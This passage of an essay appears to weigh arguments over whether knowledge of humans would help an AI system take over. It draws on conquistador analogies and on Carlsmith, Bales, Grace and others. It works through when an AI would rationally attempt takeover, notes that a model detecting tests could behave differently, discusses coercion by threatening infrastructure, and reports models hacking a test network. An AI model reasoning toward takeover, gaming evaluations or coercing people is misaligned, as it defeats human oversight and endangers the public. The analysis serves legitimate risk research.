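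He supports this with a thought experiment in which Cortés gives his equipment to 500 local warriors, trains them and goes home. The warriors would know Mexico far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would conquer it. He guesses that they would lack the experience that the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from decades of seizing distant places. This kind of cunning overlaps with knowledge, because someone who can tell what people will tolerate understands them to some extent. But it is a general skill that a newcomer can bring to a country, and Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require the newcomer to know the country well.

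AISafety.info, an introductory website, argues that intelligence confers power. Humans dominate chimpanzees because we are smarter, and a superintelligent AI could dominate us for the same reason. We can't say exactly how it would win, just as we can't predict a chess grandmaster's winning moves against us. The site lists seven things it could do: get rich, persuade people, hack into devices, copy itself, invent weapons, combine all of these in a strategy, and do something nobody has thought of. The site mentions psychological models of humans only under persuasion. They would presumably help with strategy too, but in this argument knowledge of humans is one route to power among several.

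Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone, are among the six writers of a 2025 statement of that view. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, make five main points:

1. AI abilities won't stop at the human level.
2. Superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
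4. Building such systems would be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy could avert the catastrophe.

The arguments for AI takeover considered here don't rely on superior knowledge of humans, and one of their examples suggests that an AI can win without it. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and within days it was far better than any person. The poker program Pluribus also needed no knowledge of the people it could beat.

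### If ignorant conquerors won

Kokotajlo's cases give some reason to doubt the claim that AI systems are more dangerous because they know more than the conquerors did. If three men built empires with little data, a lack of data wasn't what limited them.

Removing a handicap arguably helps at least a little, but how much depends on how often the handicap causes defeat. Suppose a conqueror needs enough allies, good enough weapons and enough knowledge, and has independent chances of 50%, 60% and 90% of getting them. The chance of getting all three is 27%, and perfect knowledge would raise it only to 30%. If the chance of knowing enough were 30% instead, the conqueror would start with a 9% chance of success, and perfect knowledge would more than triple it.

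We can't tell from the winners alone which of these is closer to the truth. When asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar. He added that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. Ignorance of the country presumably helped to kill these men, so lack of knowledge may have been what stopped many explorers, although not the three who became famous. Kokotajlo also thinks the Americas had no other empires as large as those Cortés and Pizarro conquered, in which case better maps would mainly have saved explorers' lives rather than led to more conquests.

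His cases are therefore good evidence that a conqueror can succeed without knowing much, but they are little evidence for or against premise 3, that more knowledge makes victory more likely.

### Can more knowledge still make the difference?

Knowledge might make up for an attacker's lack of soldiers or weapons. According to one comment on Kokotajlo's talk, 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, and he could recruit them only because he had learned who hated the Mexica. Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which an attacker persuades people to obey by defeating rivals and looking like the safest claimant to support. The attacker can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next fight.

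In such a process, a small advantage at each step compounds. Suppose a force of 500 grows by half after every victory, so that it passes one million after 19 victories. If it has a 90% chance of winning each fight and a single defeat would destroy it, it has a 14% chance of getting that far. If better knowledge raises its chance of winning each fight to 95%, the overall chance rises to 38%. Real conquerors can survive some defeats, as Cortés did in 1520, so better knowledge would help them less than this. But this compounding is probably the best argument for expecting knowledge of people to matter in a gradual takeover.

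Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which one group of humans with AI advisers defeats the others, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. These advisers would have to be good at influencing people. That may not require knowing much about each person, since personal details made AI systems only slightly more persuasive in the largest experiment on the subject.

Another reply is that conquerors learn from each other. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at a meeting in 1532, and Kokotajlo presumes he was following Cortés's example. A commenter on the talk points out that Pizarro was illiterate but didn't need to read about Cortés, because he was in the Americas when Mexico fell.

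Pizarro had learned from Cortés's example to capture the ruler. Knowing this method is different from knowing the Inca, and the method works only where it suits the target. The Montejos had the same example but struggled for two decades in Yucatán, where there was no single ruler to capture. Even in Peru, an independent Inca state held out until 1572. An AI system may have read about every recorded conquest, but the people defending themselves can read about them too, unlike Atahualpa, who apparently knew nothing of what had happened to Moctezuma.

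Knowledge of an opponent might also matter more when the opponent is stronger. The Spaniards had steel and horses, so extra knowledge may have added little. An AI system that starts in a data centre would be much weaker in most respects than governments, which have armies and can cut its power, and a weak attacker needs to find its opponent's weaknesses. The amateurish Go program that beat KataGo won by exploiting such a weakness.

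This is a good reply, but it means relying on Go instead of the conquistadors as evidence. KataGo's adversary could also query a copy of KataGo without limit. In a conflict between people and an AI system, mostly the people would have this kind of access. Developers can run a copy of a model through thousands of simulated situations, while an AI system has no copy of a government to test. The developers' advantage would shrink if the model could detect tests and behaved differently in them.

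### Easy and difficult takeovers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that for an AI system to attempt takeover rationally, it would have to be able to make plans and carry them out, care about outcomes far enough in the future, and expect to do better by trying than by behaving well. Knowledge is a minimum requirement, since the system must know enough about the world to notice the paths to takeover and what it could gain from them.

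Carlsmith finds that the classic arguments, including those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, rely heavily on the assumption that takeover will be easy, with some systems almost certain to succeed and able to do so by many different methods. In that case, the details of a system's motives matter much less, because even a slight preference for ruling the world could be enough. Further knowledge of humans would presumably matter less too, since the system could choose a method that doesn't depend on it.

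If success is uncertain, the system has to weigh the risk of failure. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, peaceful cooperation at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. It should attempt takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If failure is worse, at −100, the threshold rises to 80%.

In this situation, knowing more can make takeover either more or less likely. Suppose the 60% threshold applies, and a system thinks it is equally likely to be in a world where humans are easy to beat (a 90% chance of success) or one where they are hard to beat (40%). Without further information, it estimates its chance at 65%, attempts takeover, and succeeds 65% of the time. If it could find out which world it was in, it would attempt takeover only in the easy one, and the overall chance of a successful takeover would fall to 45%. But if the two chances were 80% and 20%, an uninformed system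 would never try, while an informed one would succeed 40% of the time. Better information leaves the system better off in both examples, as Blackwell's theorem implies, but it makes humans safer only in the first.

The knowledge a system would need also depends on the kind of power it seeks. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power-to, the ability to do things in general. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to, because money and computers are useful for almost any goal. A system can gain this kind of power without reducing anyone else's. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer while other people become healthier.

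An AI system seeking power over people would need to predict how they would react to its orders and threats. A system could instead leave people helpless by taking the land, energy and raw materials they depend on. It wouldn't have to control them, so it could do this without understanding them very well. Bales thinks a system is most likely to do this if its goals are so large that no amount of resources is enough.

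Bales also describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to gain power over people but still weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance. A much stronger system would have little reason to control people. Knowledge of humans is presumably most useful in this zone. Even there, Bales thinks trade might serve the system better than force, because people would retaliate with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled.

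Bales ends with ten claims that would help establish that AI will disempower humanity. They concern the systems' goals, abilities and numbers, the power that humans hand over to them, and the situation they act in. Bales does not include a claim that AI systems must know humans better than humans know themselves, although such knowledge could be part of being more capable. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest of these claims speculative.

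### The sceptics

AISafety.info's comparison with chimpanzees suggests that humans are powerful because each of us is clever. The writer David Chapman objects that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks our power began to grow only a few thousand years ago, as culture accumulated, not because we had become more intelligent. That date may be too late, since people with fire and spears had reached Australia and the Americas long before then. But those people also relied on what earlier generations had worked out.

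Grace (2022) makes a similar point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in America today, can order drinks from across the oceans because of what his society has learned and his place in it.

If stored knowledge made humans powerful, that partly favours AI systems, because a system that has read most of it starts with a great deal of it. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would also easily beat people at extracting it. But a person can use their society's knowledge only because others employ them, pay them and let them own things, and people could refuse all of this to an AI system. Much of our stored knowledge is also about crops, metals and machines, which would help an attacker build things but wouldn't help it predict how an opponent will respond.

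Grace also asks how much better anyone could get at predicting people. Nobody, however clever, can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, because the game is so simple. There may also be little room to get better at predicting people, but because they are so complicated that every observer soon reaches a limit.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a fuller argument for such a limit in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They compare societies to the weather, where better models improve forecasts for the next few days but hardly help with the distant future. Small errors grow until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. If errors in our picture of a society doubled every month, someone whose picture was 1,000 times more precise could forecast only about ten months further ahead (2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000).

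Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to have their greatest advantage in work that people can check fairly soon, such as engineering and hacking, and a much smaller one in long-term strategy. They also think we should compare an AI system that has long-term goals with humans who have powerful AI tools, not with humans alone. They are sceptical about manipulation too, because being smarter only helps so much in persuading someone, as when an adult tries to talk a child out of a toy.

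Some of Barak and Edelman's evidence is weak. They infer that intelligence matters less for long-term decisions from Swedish data in which the heads of large companies had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average on the army's cognitive tests, while doctors had scored 1.2 above. But companies choose their leaders for many reasons besides intelligence, and we can infer little from differences among people about a system far outside the human range.

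The comparison with the weather is stronger, but it mostly counts against plans that have to foresee everything. Kokotajlo's conquerors acted, watched what happened and adjusted. If errors double every month, a system that corrects its understanding of the situation every week never has to rely on a very inaccurate one. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay also objected that an AI system needs only one plan that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every plan. Their argument applies to keeping power for decades, which strategic success requires. The Iranian public's response in 2026 also surprised the attackers within weeks, so a quick plan doesn't always avoid this problem.

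In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, reject the assumption that intelligence brings power. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that a very capable system needn't have much of it. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more jobs will consist of directing AI.

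AI had become much more capable by the time Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. In their medical example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

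Taking over the world is an extremely open-ended task, so this gap is some evidence against an imminent takeover, although it could close. The argument about slow organisations is less reassuring. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but a hacker can attack the hospital without its permission. Kapoor and colleagues also think that people can, and often should, ease bottlenecks. If armies and companies put AI systems in charge of more of their work, the systems will acquire power without having to outwit anyone, a possibility Bales lists.

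### Where an AI system would differ from an army

An AI system's clearest advantage over an army or a state would be in acting on what it knows. If the same system did the analysis and made the decisions, it wouldn't have to convince a sceptical superior, as junior Israeli officers had to in 1973 and 2023. Its copies could also share whatever one of them learned.

But copies would add more speed than judgement. If 101 independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the advisers are copies of one model and a shared mistaken assumption leads them to make the same errors, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Different AI systems might make different mistakes, but then they would have to trust each other, as human allies must.

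Speed would also help against an adversary who adapts. A system that could finish an operation in minutes might succeed before any government could respond. But defenders with their own AI systems could react quickly too, and a takeover that took months would give people time to adapt.

The system might also fail to predict how a society would respond to an AI takeover, despite its knowledge of humans, because the records of past behavior it learned from don't include such a response. People who discovered a takeover might panic, surrender, fight or unplug their computers. The attack would affect which of these they did, just as the bombing of Iran changed what Iranians were willing to do.

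An AI system's greatest weakness would be its lack of means. It has no soldiers, and without people or robots it can't repair a power line. Grace lists other things that help in gaining power, including money, social standing, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness, and AI systems aren't guaranteed any of them. People may hesitate to rely on a system whose aims they can't check. An AI system could earn money, hire people or acquire the means from organisations that had come to depend on it. But for a system that isn't far beyond human abilities, these means look scarcer than knowledge of humans, so a lack of them is more likely to be what limits it.

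### Hacking

Knowledge leads to success most directly in computer security. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program can often exploit it from the same computer, without gathering forces or persuading a commander to act. The attacker mainly needs targeting knowledge, which in this case is more about machines than people.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find one. An earlier OpenAI model had failed in every attempt. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in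 computing.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test is strong evidence that a model can learn how to break into an unfamiliar network and then do it, but no security team was watching, so it didn't test what happens when the adversary adapts. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's national cyber security agency nevertheless responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

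Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but in 2026 they were finding flaws much faster than they were fixing them. To fix a flaw, someone has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and get users to install it. Suppose AI systems find 100 flaws a week in a program and its maintainers can repair 20. After a year, 4,160 known flaws will remain unrepaired, and finding 200 a week wouldn't speed up the repairs. Extra knowledge does little for defenders because they are limited by how fast they can repair flaws, and an attacker needs only one that is still open.

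Some warnings about AI depend almost entirely on its knowledge of software. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. To do this, an AI system would need to understand software extremely well, but it could know fairly little about human societies.

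But an AI system could control the world's computers without controlling humanity's future. Israel had access to Tehran's cameras and databases for years, which helped it kill Khamenei but didn't let it choose his successor. The AI system would have far more power than Israel had, because it could do terrible damage by shutting down the computers that banks, hospitals and electricity grids depend on. To make people obey by threatening this, it would have to judge what they would give up and convince them that it would keep its side of a bargain. People might also disconnect the machines despite the enormous harm this would cause, and predicting how many would do so requires the sort of knowledge that the planners of the war with Iran lacked.
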